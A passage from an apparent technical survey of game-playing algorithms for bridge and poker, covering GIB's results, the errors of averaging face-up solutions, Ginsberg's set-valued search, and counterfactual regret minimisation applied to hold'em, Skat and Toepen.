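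### How well GIB played

Ginsberg tested GIB's card play on Bridge Master, a commercial set of 180 declarer problems at five levels of difficulty. Bridge Master rearranges the defenders' cards if necessary to make a wrong line of play fail, so a lucky guess rarely succeeds. GIB had 90 seconds for each deal, and Bridge Baron had 10 seconds for each card.

| Solved, out of 36 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
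| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GIB | 31 | 23 | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| Bridge Baron | 16 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

GIB solved 100 problems. Bridge Baron solved 31 according to these figures, although the published total is 33. Most of GIB's mistakes came from failing to combine several chances of success, which the problems at levels 2 and 3 often require. Harder problems more often depend on a complicated ending, which a search can find. GIB solved 116 when it had more time, samples of 100 deals and hand-written explanations of the opponents' bids.

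In 1998 GIB also joined 34 of the world's best card players in a contest of twelve harder problems. It sampled 500 worlds for each decision and took about ten minutes per deal, while the humans had up to 90 minutes. GIB led at the halfway point and finished twelfth. Earlier tests had suggested that more time would make little or no difference to its play.

Problem sets test whether a player can find one clever line, so Ginsberg also compared GIB with humans on ordinary deals. He counted how often a declarer's lead turned a contract that could succeed with all cards visible into one that could not. GIB, playing against itself, made such errors about as often as humans in world and national championships. This comparison slightly favours GIB, because human declarers also set problems that exploit what the defenders cannot see, and the error count does not measure that skill.

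Match results are harder to interpret because luck affects them so much. Bridge teams play the same cards at two tables and convert the difference in score into International Match Points (IMPs). An expert gains about 1.5 IMPs per deal over an average club player, but the result of a single deal has a standard deviation of about 5.5. GIB lost a 14-deal match to the world champions Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg by 6.4 IMPs. Over 14 deals, even the gap between an expert and a club player is about 21 IMPs, roughly one standard deviation of the match total, so the match is weak evidence of who was stronger.

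GIB won the World Computer Bridge Championship in 1998 and again in 2000. In the 2000 round robin, it finished only one point ahead of another program, WBridge. In the final, WBridge conceded after 58 deals, when it trailed GIB by 101 IMPs, or about 2.4 standard deviations.

In separate 20-deal bidding contests, GIB scored +2 IMPs in 1998 and +9 in 2000, with zero set as the average expert result. Ginsberg still rated its bidding below expert level, because its database happened to cover most of the problems.

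GIB's competitors soon switched to similar methods. Cazenave and Ventos (2019), in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*, still called PIMC the state of the art. *Optimizing αµ* reports that a version of WBridge5, which uses PIMC, won the world title in 2016, 2017 and 2018. But Bouzy, Rimbaud and Ventos, in *Recursive Monte Carlo Search for Bridge Card Play*, found that PIMC stops improving beyond a certain amount of computing power. More samples make the average of the face-up values more accurate, but some reasons for choosing a card do not affect those values.

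### What face-up values leave out

One such reason is to gain information. Suppose four tricks remain at no trumps and South, the declarer, needs all of them. South is on lead with ♠A J 3 and ♦A, and dummy has ♠K 10 2 and ♦2. The defenders hold ♠Q 9 8 7 6 and ♦K Q J between them, four cards each. There are 70 ways to divide these cards, and we can treat them as equally likely.

South has to win three spade tricks without losing one to the queen, which is always possible if South knows who has it. South can finesse by making that defender play just before a hand that can beat the queen if it is played and can otherwise win with the jack or 10. A face-up search therefore finds four tricks in all 70 worlds, whether South leads the ♦A or the ♠3.

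With the cards hidden, leading the ♦A first is better. In ten of the 70 worlds, one defender has no diamonds and must therefore hold four of the five missing spades. South can finesse against that defender and always succeeds, because if the other defender has the queen, it is their only spade and falls under the first high spade. In the other 60 worlds, South has to guess and is right half the time. Leading the ♦A first therefore succeeds in 40 of the 70 worlds.

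If South starts with the ♠3, the best play succeeds in 36 worlds. South could, for example, win with dummy's king and finesse against East on the next trick. This works in the 35 worlds where East has the queen and in the one where the queen is West's only spade.

PIMC scores the two leads equally, however many worlds it samples. In each world it assumes that South will later finesse in the right direction, even though South cannot tell the worlds apart. This error is now called strategy fusion. GIB tended to postpone difficult decisions, so it sometimes gathered information by accident, but some of its mistakes on Bridge Master came from failing to gather it.

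Face-up values also don't reflect any benefit from hiding information, since they are calculated as if the opponents could already see every card. *Optimizing αµ* notes that bridge programs add separate rules for this, such as playing the less revealing of two equivalent cards. GIB's bidding similarly ignored what a bid would reveal to the defenders, whereas human experts sometimes avoid a descriptive bid to keep that information from them.

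A face-up search also cannot show any benefit from misleading an opponent, which Ann needs to do in the five-card game. She always knows the deal, so she has only one world to solve and sampling introduces no error. When she holds the 3 and 2, the search correctly finds that either lead leaves her with one point if Bob can see her cards. A solver like DDS would treat the two cards as equivalent and consider only the higher. Ann would then lead the 3 every time, which Bob can exploit.

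## The errors in averaging over face-up solutions, 1996 to 2001

Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, argued that a larger sample of worlds would not fix PIMC's mistakes. Other researchers had suggested that a statistically significant sample would be enough to deal with the hidden cards in bridge. Frank and Basin traced the mistakes to two separate errors, strategy fusion and non-locality, which both remain even if a program examines every possible world.

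### The best-defence model

To show that a play is a mistake, one needs a standard of correct play, and bridge is far too large for anyone to compute an equilibrium. Frank and Basin therefore used a simpler game, the best-defence model, in which one side does not know the hidden cards and the other side knows them all. It makes three assumptions:

- The defenders see every card, while the declarer sees only their own hand and dummy.
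- The defenders choose their play after the declarer has chosen a strategy, and they know what that strategy is.
- The declarer uses a pure strategy.

Bridge books usually analyse problems this way, looking for the line of play that succeeds against the largest share of possible layouts if the defenders make no mistakes. If the only question is whether the contract succeeds, a strategy's value is the total probability of the layouts in which it succeeds whatever the defenders do. The model also avoids the difficulty of partnerships, because two defenders who both see every card can act as one player with perfect recall.

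### Strategy fusion

In the earlier spade guess, PIMC made the error of strategy fusion by assuming that South could play differently in worlds South could not tell apart. *GIB* gives a simpler example, a contract that depends on the queen of spades, which West and East are equally likely to hold. The declarer has four lines of play.

| Line | West has the queen | East has the queen | PIMC's average | Real chance |
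| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: play West for the queen | succeeds | fails | ½ | ½ |
| B: play East for the queen | fails | succeeds | ½ | ½ |
| C: wait, then choose A or B | succeeds | succeeds | 1 | ½ |
| D: a line that works either way | succeeds | succeeds | 1 | 1 |

After line C, the declarer must choose again and knows no more than before, but a face-up solver chooses A in one world and B in the other. PIMC therefore scores C and D equally and picks between them at random. This explains why GIB did badly on the Bridge Master problems that require a declarer to combine several chances.

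The error is easy to write down. Let u(s, w) be the result that strategy s guarantees in world w, and suppose there are n equally likely worlds. PIMC credits a card with

(1/n) Σ_w max_s u(s, w),

where s ranges over the strategies that begin with that card. The most a declarer can guarantee with a single pure strategy is

max_s (1/n) Σ_w u(s, w).

The first quantity is never smaller than the second, because in the first, s can change from world to world. A larger sample improves the estimate of the first quantity but does not reduce the difference between the two.

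### Non-locality

When cards are hidden, a position's value can depend on parts of the game tree outside its own subtree, which Frank and Basin called non-locality. A face-up solver calculates each position's value from its subtree alone.

Suppose two tricks remain at no trumps and South, the declarer, needs both. Dummy, sitting North, has ♠A and ♠Q, and South has two small clubs. The defenders hold ♠K, ♠5, ♦A and ♦2 between them. West leads the ♠5, and dummy must play the ace or the queen.

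| West's other card | East's cards | Dummy plays the ace | Dummy plays the queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ♠K | ♦A ♦2 | fails | succeeds |
| ♦A | ♠K ♦2 | succeeds | fails |
| ♦2 | ♠K ♦A | succeeds | fails |

If East has the king, it is East's only spade, and the ace captures it. The ace therefore succeeds in two worlds out of three, so PIMC plays it.

Neither dummy nor South has a diamond. If West had one, leading it would win a trick for the defence and defeat the contract at once. A defender who sees this leads a spade only when he has no diamond, so the spade lead means that West started with the king and the 5. Against such a defender, playing the queen always succeeds in this position and playing the ace never does.

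West could have led a diamond but did not, and the mistake comes from ignoring that branch of the tree. Strategy fusion is not the cause, because the declarer has only one real decision left. The sample is not too small either, since the table includes every world.

GIB's weights would correct this mistake, since leading the ♠5 is an error in both worlds where West has a diamond. In other positions, no fixed weights are right, because in each world an informed defender decides whether to let the declarer reach the position based on what the declarer plans to do there.

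### A game with five worlds

Li and colleagues give a small game in which both errors occur. There are five equally likely worlds, and only the defender knows which is real. The defender moves first, to position B or C. The declarer sees the position but not the world, and chooses l or r at B, or L or R at C. A 1 in the table means the declarer wins.

| World | B, then l | B, then r | C, then L | C, then R |
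| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the cards face up, the declarer has a winning reply at both positions in every world. Open-card solving therefore scores each world as 1 for the declarer, so the average is 1.

A declarer who does not know which world is the actual one has four pure strategies, each giving a reply to both positions the defender can choose. A strategy succeeds only in the worlds where both replies win, because if either reply loses, the defender will choose the position where declarer makes it.

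| Strategy | Worlds where both replies win | Guaranteed average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l and L | 1, 2 | 2/5 |
| l and R | 3 | 1/5 |
| r and L | none | 0 |
| r and R | 4, 5 | 2/5 |

The best pure strategy therefore guarantees 2/5. But when B is considered alone, l looks better than r because it wins in three worlds and r wins in only two. At C, R looks better than L for the same reason. PIMC therefore chooses l and R, which together guarantee only 1/5 because the defender goes to C in worlds 1 and 2, where R loses, and to B in worlds 4 and 5, where l loses.

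If the declarer notices that B arises mostly in worlds 4 and 5 and switches to r, the defender can go to B in worlds 1, 2 and 3 instead. As with Ann and Bob, neither player's probabilities are defined until the other's strategy is fixed.

A declarer who may use a mixed strategy can toss a coin at each position. This guarantees a ½ chance of winning in every world, whatever the defender does.

The defender can also prevent any strategy from doing better. In worlds 1 and 2 the defender goes to B with probability ¼, and in the other three worlds with probability ½. At B, worlds 1, 2 and 3 have a combined weight of ¼ + ¼ + ½ = 1, and worlds 4 and 5 also have a combined weight of 1, so l and r each win half the time. At C, L wins with weight ¾ + ¾ = 3/2, and R with weight ½ + ½ + ½ = 3/2, so L and R are also equally good.

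The sequence-form linear program finds the best mixed strategy efficiently, but finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard. Li and colleagues attribute this difficulty to non-locality. They note that a pure strategy may still be the only option, for instance where randomising is not allowed.

### Vector minimaxing and payoff reduction

*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) compared PIMC with two new algorithms that give each position a list of results, one for each world.

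Vector minimaxing removes strategy fusion. At a defender's turn, it takes the worst result in each world, because the defenders know which world they are in. At the declarer's turn, it must choose one list of results for all the worlds, and it takes the one with the best average. In the queen-of-spades example, waiting leads to a choice between "succeeds, fails" and "fails, succeeds", so the algorithm scores line C at ½ and chooses D. It does not correct non-locality, so in the diamond ending it still plays dummy's ace, which has the better average over the three worlds.

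Payoff-reduction minimaxing adds a step to address this. It first solves every world face up and records the value at each of the defenders' turns. If a later result in some world is better for the declarer than one of that world's recorded values, the algorithm lowers the result to the recorded value. In the diamond ending, West can defeat the contract immediately in both worlds where the ace would have worked. The algorithm lowers those two successes to failures and then correctly plays the queen.

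The method is still a heuristic. In the five-world game, the declarer wins every world when the cards are face up, so the method has nothing to lower, and both algorithms choose l and R.

Frank and colleagues tested the three algorithms on simple game trees and on a large database of bridge problems. PIMC solved 66% of the bridge problems, and payoff-reduction minimaxing solved over 95%. Vector minimaxing also did better than PIMC, but by a smaller margin. The results also exposed five mistakes in the expert text that supplied the answers.

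A calculation shows why PIMC can do so badly on artificial trees. Suppose the defender and the declarer alternate, with two choices at each turn, and an independent coin toss decides the result of each line of play in each world. If each side has five turns and the declarer moves last, a face-up solver finds a win for the declarer in 98% of worlds. But the probability that a single strategy wins in both of any two given worlds is only about 0.04%. With ten worlds, the declarer can nearly always guarantee a win in only one, while PIMC reports success in almost all ten whichever move comes first. In bridge, similar lines of play tend to have similar results, so a random tree exaggerates the problem.

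The bridge problems were also small. Each gave the declarer's and dummy's cards in a single suit, so about 13 cards were in play. Ginsberg reports that Frank's program at first took several minutes on such a problem, and that a later version averaged 0.6 seconds. That version was part of a system called Finesse. Frank, Basin and Bundy (2000), in *Combining Knowledge and Search to Solve Single-Suit Bridge*, report that Finesse found an optimal solution to every problem in a standard set, explained each one in plain English, and revealed a 3% error rate in the published answers.

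These methods were too slow for a program that had to play whole deals. Bethe (2010) judged in *The State of Automated Bridge Play* that vector minimaxing brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation, and that payoff reduction avoided many errors but made the search too slow to use. A refined version solved more problems but ran ten times slower.

### Ginsberg's sets of worlds

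Ginsberg started from the way bridge experts explain their decisions. An expert might say, "I was playing for West to hold the spade queen", which describes a set of worlds where the plan succeeds. Ginsberg proposed using such a set as the value of a position instead of a number of tricks.

The simplest version gives each position one set, containing the worlds where the declarer can make the contract. At the declarer's turn, the program takes the union of the sets of the positions that each card leads to, and at a defender's turn, it takes their intersection. But this only reproduces the face-up solution. In the five-world game, B has the value {1, 2, 3} ∪ {4, 5}, which contains every world, and C's value also contains every world. The union again assumes that the declarer can choose l in some worlds and r in others.

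Ginsberg therefore made the value a collection of sets, one for each plan the declarer could adopt. If 𝓕 and 𝓖 are the collections that follow from two possible moves, the rules are:

- at the declarer's turn, 𝓕 ∪ 𝓖, which keeps all the plans from both collections as separate options
- at a defender's turn, every intersection F ∩ G with F from 𝓕 and G from 𝓖, since the declarer needs a plan for each of the defender's moves and succeeds only in worlds where both plans work

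In the five-world game, B now has the value {{1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}} and C has {{1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}}. Combining them for the defender's turn gives {1, 2}, {3}, the empty set and {4, 5}. The program drops the empty set because the other sets contain it. The best remaining sets contain two of the five worlds, which is the correct value for a pure strategy.

In the queen-of-spades example, line C has two sets of one world each, and line D has one set containing both worlds. Ginsberg proved that the method is exact under best defence, meaning that the declarer has a strategy that wins in every world of a set T if and only if T is contained in one of the sets in the final collection.

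These values are harder to search with than numbers, because neither {1, 2} nor {4, 5} is greater than the other. Ginsberg and Alan Jaffray proved that alpha-beta pruning remains valid exactly when the values form a distributive lattice. In a lattice, any two values have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. In a distributive lattice, taking one bound distributes over taking the other, as union and intersection do. Ginsberg's collections meet this condition once the program removes every set that lies inside another.

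The exact method solved endings of 16 cards quickly and endings of 32 cards, eight in each hand, in about a minute. In a 32-card ending, the declarer cannot see 16 of the cards, which can be divided between the defenders in 12,870 ways. Each additional card made the search about a hundred times slower. At that rate, a 36-card ending, with nine cards in each hand, would take around 190 years.

For full deals, Ginsberg went back to sampling. The program puts the sampled worlds in order and starts with an empty set. It then takes each world in turn, adds it to the set if a single strategy wins both there and in every world already in the set, and skips it otherwise. Each test has a yes-or-no answer, so an ordinary search can perform it by counting all worlds except the new one and those in the set as wins.

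The result depends on the order in which the program considers the worlds. In the five-world game, a program that starts with world 3 cannot add any other world and ends with a value of 1/5. It then moves the worlds it left out towards the front of the list and tries again. If it starts with world 1, it can add world 2 and reach 2/5. Ginsberg took this technique, called squeaky wheel optimization, from industrial scheduling, where a program gives priority to the tasks that its previous schedule handled worst.

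The program is also designed to avoid plans that work only for the sampled deals. If its set contains deals where West has two or three hearts and the next deal gives West four, it first tests whether one plan can handle every deal in which West has two to four hearts.

GIB used this method when it was declarer and still had time to play a deal in about a minute. It solved 163 of the 180 Bridge Master problems, up from 100 with PIMC. The largest gain was at level 3, from 12 to 34 out of 36. On the twelve problems from the 1998 contest against human experts, its score rose from 5 to 11.

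The gain in ordinary play was much smaller. In long matches between the two versions of GIB, the new one won by about 0.1 IMPs per deal, one fifteenth of the gap between an expert and an average club player. Ginsberg considered this worthwhile because declarer play was already GIB's strongest skill, but warned that the figure was noisy, since most of the swings came from differences in bidding or defence. With the usual standard deviation of 5.5 IMPs per deal, a gap of 0.1 would reach two standard errors only after about 12,000 deals. Problem sets favour the new method because they consist of deals chosen to test careful planning, and most deals do not test it. Cazenave and Ventos later returned to lists of results across worlds in their αμ search.

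### What the defenders really know

Like PIMC, Ginsberg's method assumes that the defenders see all the cards. Ginsberg gave three reasons for accepting this assumption. The side with more high cards usually wins the auction, so the defenders have fewer of them and can predict each other's hands more accurately. They can also exchange information through signals. Finally, in records of human play, defenders make fewer face-up errors than declarers from the fourth trick onwards.

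Jamroga argues in *A Defense Model for Games with Incomplete Information* that the assumption makes programs too cautious in many games. Jamroga instead proposes preparing for every action the opponents might take, while assuming that each opponent plays as well as their actual knowledge allows.

Li and colleagues show that the best-defence model can give two lines of play the same score even when one is better against real defenders. In their example, the declarer has one of three equally likely hands and must choose between two lines. A defender then has to pick one of three cards. One of the three defeats the contract on the first line, and two do on the second, but which cards these are depends on the declarer's hand. A defender who sees that hand always picks a winning card, so the model scores both lines at 0. A real defender has to guess, so the first line succeeds two times in three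 and the second only one time in three. In general, when every line fails against perfect defence, the model scores them all equally, even if some are harder to defend against than others.

Like a face-up search, the best-defence model assigns no value to deceiving the defenders, so it rules out plays like Ann's coin toss. Suppose West, defending against a trump contract, holds the ace and king of a side suit and leads the ace, while the declarer holds the queen and 3 of that suit. Expert declarers sometimes drop the queen to suggest that it is their last card in the suit. West may then lead something else for fear that the declarer will trump the king. In the model, West can see the 3 and plays the king, so dropping the queen never helps. Bethe found that even the best bridge programs of 2010 did not handle all the subtleties of deceptive play.

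The model does allow the defenders to deceive the declarer by choosing misleading cards. In the five-world game, the defender exploits the declarer's uncertainty this way.

Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) argue for maxmin play when nothing should be assumed about the opponent, because any other strategy risks a lower payoff. A player who knows something about the opponent may do better by taking that risk. Suppose the defender in the five-world game habitually goes to B in worlds 1 and 2, goes to C in worlds 4 and 5, and tosses a coin in world 3. The replies l and R, which guarantee only a 1/5 chance of winning, now win every time, while tossing a coin at each position still wins half the time. If the defender sometimes defends perfectly instead, l and R remain better as long as the probability of perfect defence is below 5/8.

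A deal from a real bridge tournament shows the danger of such reasoning. A defender had two possible plays. The first would let the contract succeed, and the second would make the declarer choose between a line that worked against 60% of the defender's possible hands and a line that worked against the other 40%. The cautious choice was the 60% line. But a defender with one of the 40% hands had to make the second play to have any chance, while a defender with one of the 60% hands seemed to have no reason to prefer it. If a defender with one of the 60% hands chose between the plays at random, the 40% line would succeed 70% of the time overall. The declarer took the 40% line. The defender, who held one of the 60% hands, had foreseen this reasoning and defeated the contract.

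## Regret minimisation since 2007: success in poker, failure to scale to trick-taking games

The declarer in that tournament deal lost because the defender had predicted the declarer's reasoning. Players who keep adjusting to each other may never settle on a strategy, as when Ann switches between the 3 and the 2 forever because Bob adapts to each. But if both players of a two-player zero-sum game adjust in the right way, the average of all the strategies they have tried approaches an equilibrium. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) used this fact to develop counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm for large card games.

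### How CFR learns

A CFR program plays all the sides itself. It usually starts by making every legal action equally likely, then passes through the game tree many times. In each pass, it does the following at every information set I:

1. It calculates the counterfactual value of each action a, v(I, a) = Σ_h π₋ᵢ(h) u(h, a), where h ranges over the histories in I. Here π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the other players' choices lead to h, and u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from choosing a at h if everyone then follows their current strategy.
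2. It subtracts the value of the player's current strategy at I, which is the average of the v(I, a) weighted by the current probabilities. The difference is the regret for not having always chosen a. The program adds it to a running total for that action.
3. It chooses the strategy for the next pass by regret matching. Actions with a positive total get probabilities in proportion to their totals, and the others get zero. If no total is positive, all actions become equally likely.

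The value is called counterfactual because π₋ᵢ leaves out the probabilities of the player's own choices, as if the player had been trying to reach I. If it included them, a player who never led a certain card would learn nothing about how to continue after leading it.

The strategy from the last pass may still be oscillating, so CFR returns the average over all passes. At each information set, this average weights each pass by the probability that the player's own choices in that pass lead there.

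### Two passes by hand

In the five-card game, we can again leave out the lead of the 5. Ann then has one decision, when she holds the 3 and 2, and Bob chooses whether to take or duck after each low lead. Making every action equally likely is already an equilibrium of this game, so CFR would have nothing to learn if it started there. Suppose instead that Ann starts by always leading the 3, while Bob takes or ducks with equal probability.

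| Action | Probability, pass 1 | Value | Total regret | Probability, pass 2 | Value | Total regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann leads the 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Ann leads the 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Bob takes the 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | −1/6 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Bob ducks the 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Bob takes the 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
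| Bob ducks the 2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/6 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/6 |

In the first pass, a lead of the 3 comes from 5 and 3 or from 3 and 2, each with weight 1/3. Taking it is worth 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 to Bob, and ducking it is worth 3 × 1/3 = 1. His current strategy averages 5/6, so his regret is −1/6 for taking and 1/6 for ducking, and in the second pass he always ducks the 3. Ann's two leads do equally well against Bob's 50–50 strategy, so her regrets are zero and she switches to choosing between her leads with equal probability.

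In the second pass, Bob ducks every 3 and takes every 2, so Ann starts to regret leading the 3 and will lead only the 2 in the third pass. Over the first two passes, she has led the 3 with an average probability of 3/4, which has an exploitability of 1/6, half that of her starting strategy. The third pass brings her average to exactly 1/2, the equilibrium, but the fourth lowers it to 3/8. The average keeps swinging around the equilibrium by smaller and smaller amounts.

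### The guarantee and its cost

If both players' average regrets are small, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Let s be Bob's average score over all the passes. Bob's average regret is the most a fixed strategy could have averaged against Ann's choices, minus s. Ann's average regret is s minus the lowest average a fixed strategy could have held Bob to. Adding the two cancels s and leaves the gap between the most Bob can score against Ann's average strategy and the least Ann can allow against his. After two passes, these figures are 7/6 and 5/6, and each player's regret is 1/6. If both regrets are below ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies.

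Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets, so it is enough to reduce each of these separately. After T passes of regret matching, the average regret is at most

Δ |𝓘| √A / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, |𝓘| is the number of information sets, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. For Bob, who has two information sets with two actions each and scores between 0 and 3, the bound is about 8.5/√T. It falls to 0.01 only after 720,000 passes. CFR usually converges much faster than the bound requires.

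A program running counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) has to store only a total regret and an average probability for each action at each information set. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) notes that efficient methods for linear programs need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets. A full pass of CFR still visits every history.

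The proof requires two players, a zero-sum game and perfect recall. Gibson (2014) reports in *Regret Minimization in Games* that with three or more players, CFR generally does not reach an equilibrium, even in small games. Gibson proved that it still eliminates strictly dominated plays, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Gibson's CFR programs also won six of the seven three-player poker events they entered between 2010 and 2013. A CFR program for Hearts might also play well, but it would not be guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

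### Solving limit hold'em

Texas hold'em is a form of poker in which each player gets two private cards and five shared cards appear face up between rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the bet sizes and the number of raises. The two-player limit game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries. In January 2015, Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin announced that they had essentially solved it.

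"Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved" used a variant called CFR⁺, which resets negative regret totals to zero after each pass. In the five-card example, Ann's total for leading the 3 falls to −1 after three passes, so ordinary CFR would not choose that lead again until its total rose above zero. CFR⁺ returns to an action as soon as it becomes useful. In practice the current strategy also converges, so the program did not need the average strategy.

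The regrets and strategy would have filled 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to 10.9. The program divided the game into 110,565 parts and spread them over 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. A pass took about an hour. After 1,579 passes, 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computation, the exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.)

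"Essentially solved" here means that a lifetime of perfect counter-play would be too short to reveal a winning edge with 95% confidence. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over 61 million hands has a standard error of about 0.00064 big blinds. An edge must be about 1.64 times as large, or just over a thousandth of a big blind per hand, to be detected at that confidence level. The remaining exploitability is slightly below this threshold.

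The solution also showed that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand and should almost never open by just matching the big blind.

The same method is infeasible for Skat. Skat has at least 5.6 × 10¹⁹ information sets at the start of the ninth trick, about 175,000 times the total for hold'em before removing symmetries. If each information set needed as much computation as in hold'em, solving Skat would take around 160 million core-years, and this counts only one decision in one contract.

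### Sampling the tree and replacing the table

A program can shorten each pass by visiting only part of the tree. Zinkevich and colleagues dealt one random set of cards per pass and updated only the information sets that deal could reach. In their largest test, on a simplified form of hold'em, each pass visited 18,496 of 1.65 trillion game states. After 200 million passes, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, but the strategy was close to an equilibrium of the simplified game.

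Monte Carlo CFR, introduced in 2009, extends this idea to the players' actions. In its external-sampling version, the program tries every action of one player but samples the deal and the opponents' actions, then does the same for the next player. It scales up the regrets from the parts of the tree it visits to keep the estimates correct on average. The estimates are still noisy, so the program needs more passes.

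For Skat, such a pass would be short. A player can play the first eight cards of a ten-card hand in at most 1,814,400 orders, so a pass updates at most that many of the player's decisions at the start of the ninth trick. But visiting each of the 5.6 × 10¹⁹ information sets at that point even once would take at least 30 trillion passes. Sampling also doesn't shrink the table, since the program still needs an entry for every information set it has to play well.

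Deep CFR, a neural version of CFR that Brown, Lerer and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the table of regrets with a neural network that predicts the regret of each action from the cards and the play so far. The network can generalise to information sets that the program has never visited from similar ones. But the quality of the strategy depends on the network's errors, which are hard to bound in a game where changing one card can change the right play. Deep CFR was tested on poker, and most later work on trick-taking games has used other kinds of self-play learning.

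### Merging hands

For years before the 2015 solution, poker researchers relied on abstraction, which merges similar situations to get a smaller game. A program solves the smaller game with CFR and uses the resulting strategy in the full game.

In hold'em, a hand's chance of winning is a fairly good measure of its strength. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands by the expected square of this chance after the last card appears. A hand certain to end up with a 50% chance gets 0.25, while a hand equally likely to become a sure winner or a sure loser gets 0.5. The second is more useful because its owner will know whether to bet. Sorting the hands into ten groups in each betting round reduced the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ to 5.73 × 10⁷. Using four processors, the program then took under 14 days to find a strategy whose exploitability in the simplified game was only 2.2 thousandths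 of a small bet (a small bet equals the big blind).

An opponent in the real game does not have to use these groups. Bowling and colleagues measured the exploitability of Hyperborean, a program that the University of Alberta built with CFR and abstraction, in full limit hold'em. The 2007 version could lose up to 298 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while a player who always folds loses 750. Against the essentially perfect strategy, it lost only 27. The 2009 version lost 19 in that match, although its exploitability had risen to 441. Match results are therefore a poor guide to how badly a clever opponent could beat a program, and in full-sized bridge or Skat nobody can calculate exploitability as a check.

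Abstraction still produced strong poker programs because poker suits it. A player can hold only 1,326 pairs of private cards and usually has at most three actions: fold, call or raise. The cards do not affect which actions are legal, and they stay in the hand until the end. A Skat player can be dealt any of 64,512,240 hands, and a bridge player any of about 635 billion. In those games, the cards are also the actions. *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games* (Solinas, Rebstock and Buro, 2019) attributes the failure of poker methods in trick-taking games to this. Any single card can greatly change the value of a position, so an abstraction small enough to be useful tends to leave out something important.

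The Dutch game Toepen shows how much one card can matter. In the two-player form, each player gets four cards from a 32-card pack and must follow suit, and whoever wins the last trick wins the hand. The cards rank 10, 9, 8, 7, ace, king, queen, jack, from high to low. A player who holds the four highest hearts and has the lead always wins. If the player has the 7 of clubs instead of the 7 of hearts, they can guarantee a win in only about 80% of deals. The best plan is to lead the club first, which fails if the opponent has a higher club and no hearts. A player with all four top hearts but without the lead wins only if the opponent has a heart, which happens 48% of the time.

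Merging can also force a player to treat opposite situations alike. *A Game-theoretic Approach to the Card Game Toepen* (Le, 2021) gives the example of a player with three legal cards who must respond to the 8 of clubs. If all three are clubs, a high one may win the trick. If none are clubs, the player cannot win the trick and should throw a low card. A program that groups hands by average rank cannot distinguish these cases.

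### Reduced versions of Toepen

Le applied external-sampling CFR to Toepen with smaller packs. In Toepen, a player may raise the stake before playing a card, and the opponent must then accept or fold. The table gives the number of information sets after merging hands that differ only in suit names, which loses no strategic information.

| Pack | Cards each | Without betting | With betting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
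| 6 cards in two suits | 2 | 21 | 2,130 |
| 6 cards in three suits | 2 | 14 | 954 |
| 9 cards in three suits | 2 | 48 | 5,586 |
| 9 cards in three suits | 3 | 1,173 | 376,958 |

Adding one card to each hand makes the nine-card game 24 times as large without betting and 67 times as large with it. Difficulty did not depend on size alone. Without betting, the program got closer to an equilibrium with nine cards in three suits than with six, perhaps because a larger pack makes more decisions obvious. The game with six cards in two suits was the easiest to learn without betting and the hardest with it. Le suggests that betting makes otherwise pointless plays worthwhile, such as throwing away a 10 to make a later bluff more believable.

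In the three-card game with betting, the program was still far from a solution after 100,000 passes. The players' best replies gained a combined 0.914 points, in a game where a hand without raises is worth one point. Le estimated the best replies with sampled CFR too, so the true figure may be higher.

Le used this game to compare different ways of merging information sets. Each abstract strategy played against an unabstracted one that had trained for the same number of passes. The best abstraction ignored the order of the bets and kept only the current stake, which halved the number of information sets. Reducing each hand to its average rank, number of high cards and number of suits did worse. A strategy that used the whole history but ignored the player's own hand fell behind quickly, even though it had about 200,000 information sets. A strategy with only four information sets, based solely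 on the number of legal actions, took longer to fall behind. The unabstracted opponent played poorly, so these results mainly show what helps early in training, but they agree with what Solinas and colleagues say about trick-taking games in general.

Le counts at most about 1.7 × 10¹³ information sets in full two-player Toepen. This is close to the size of limit hold'em, so the computing effort that solved that game might be enough for Toepen too. A Toepen player makes only four card plays, compared with ten in Skat and thirteen in bridge.

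### Solving again during play

No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to store in a table. Programs have still beaten top professionals at it. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* describes two of them. Each first computed a rough strategy for the whole game with sampled CFR, then refined it during play by solving the part of the game it had reached.

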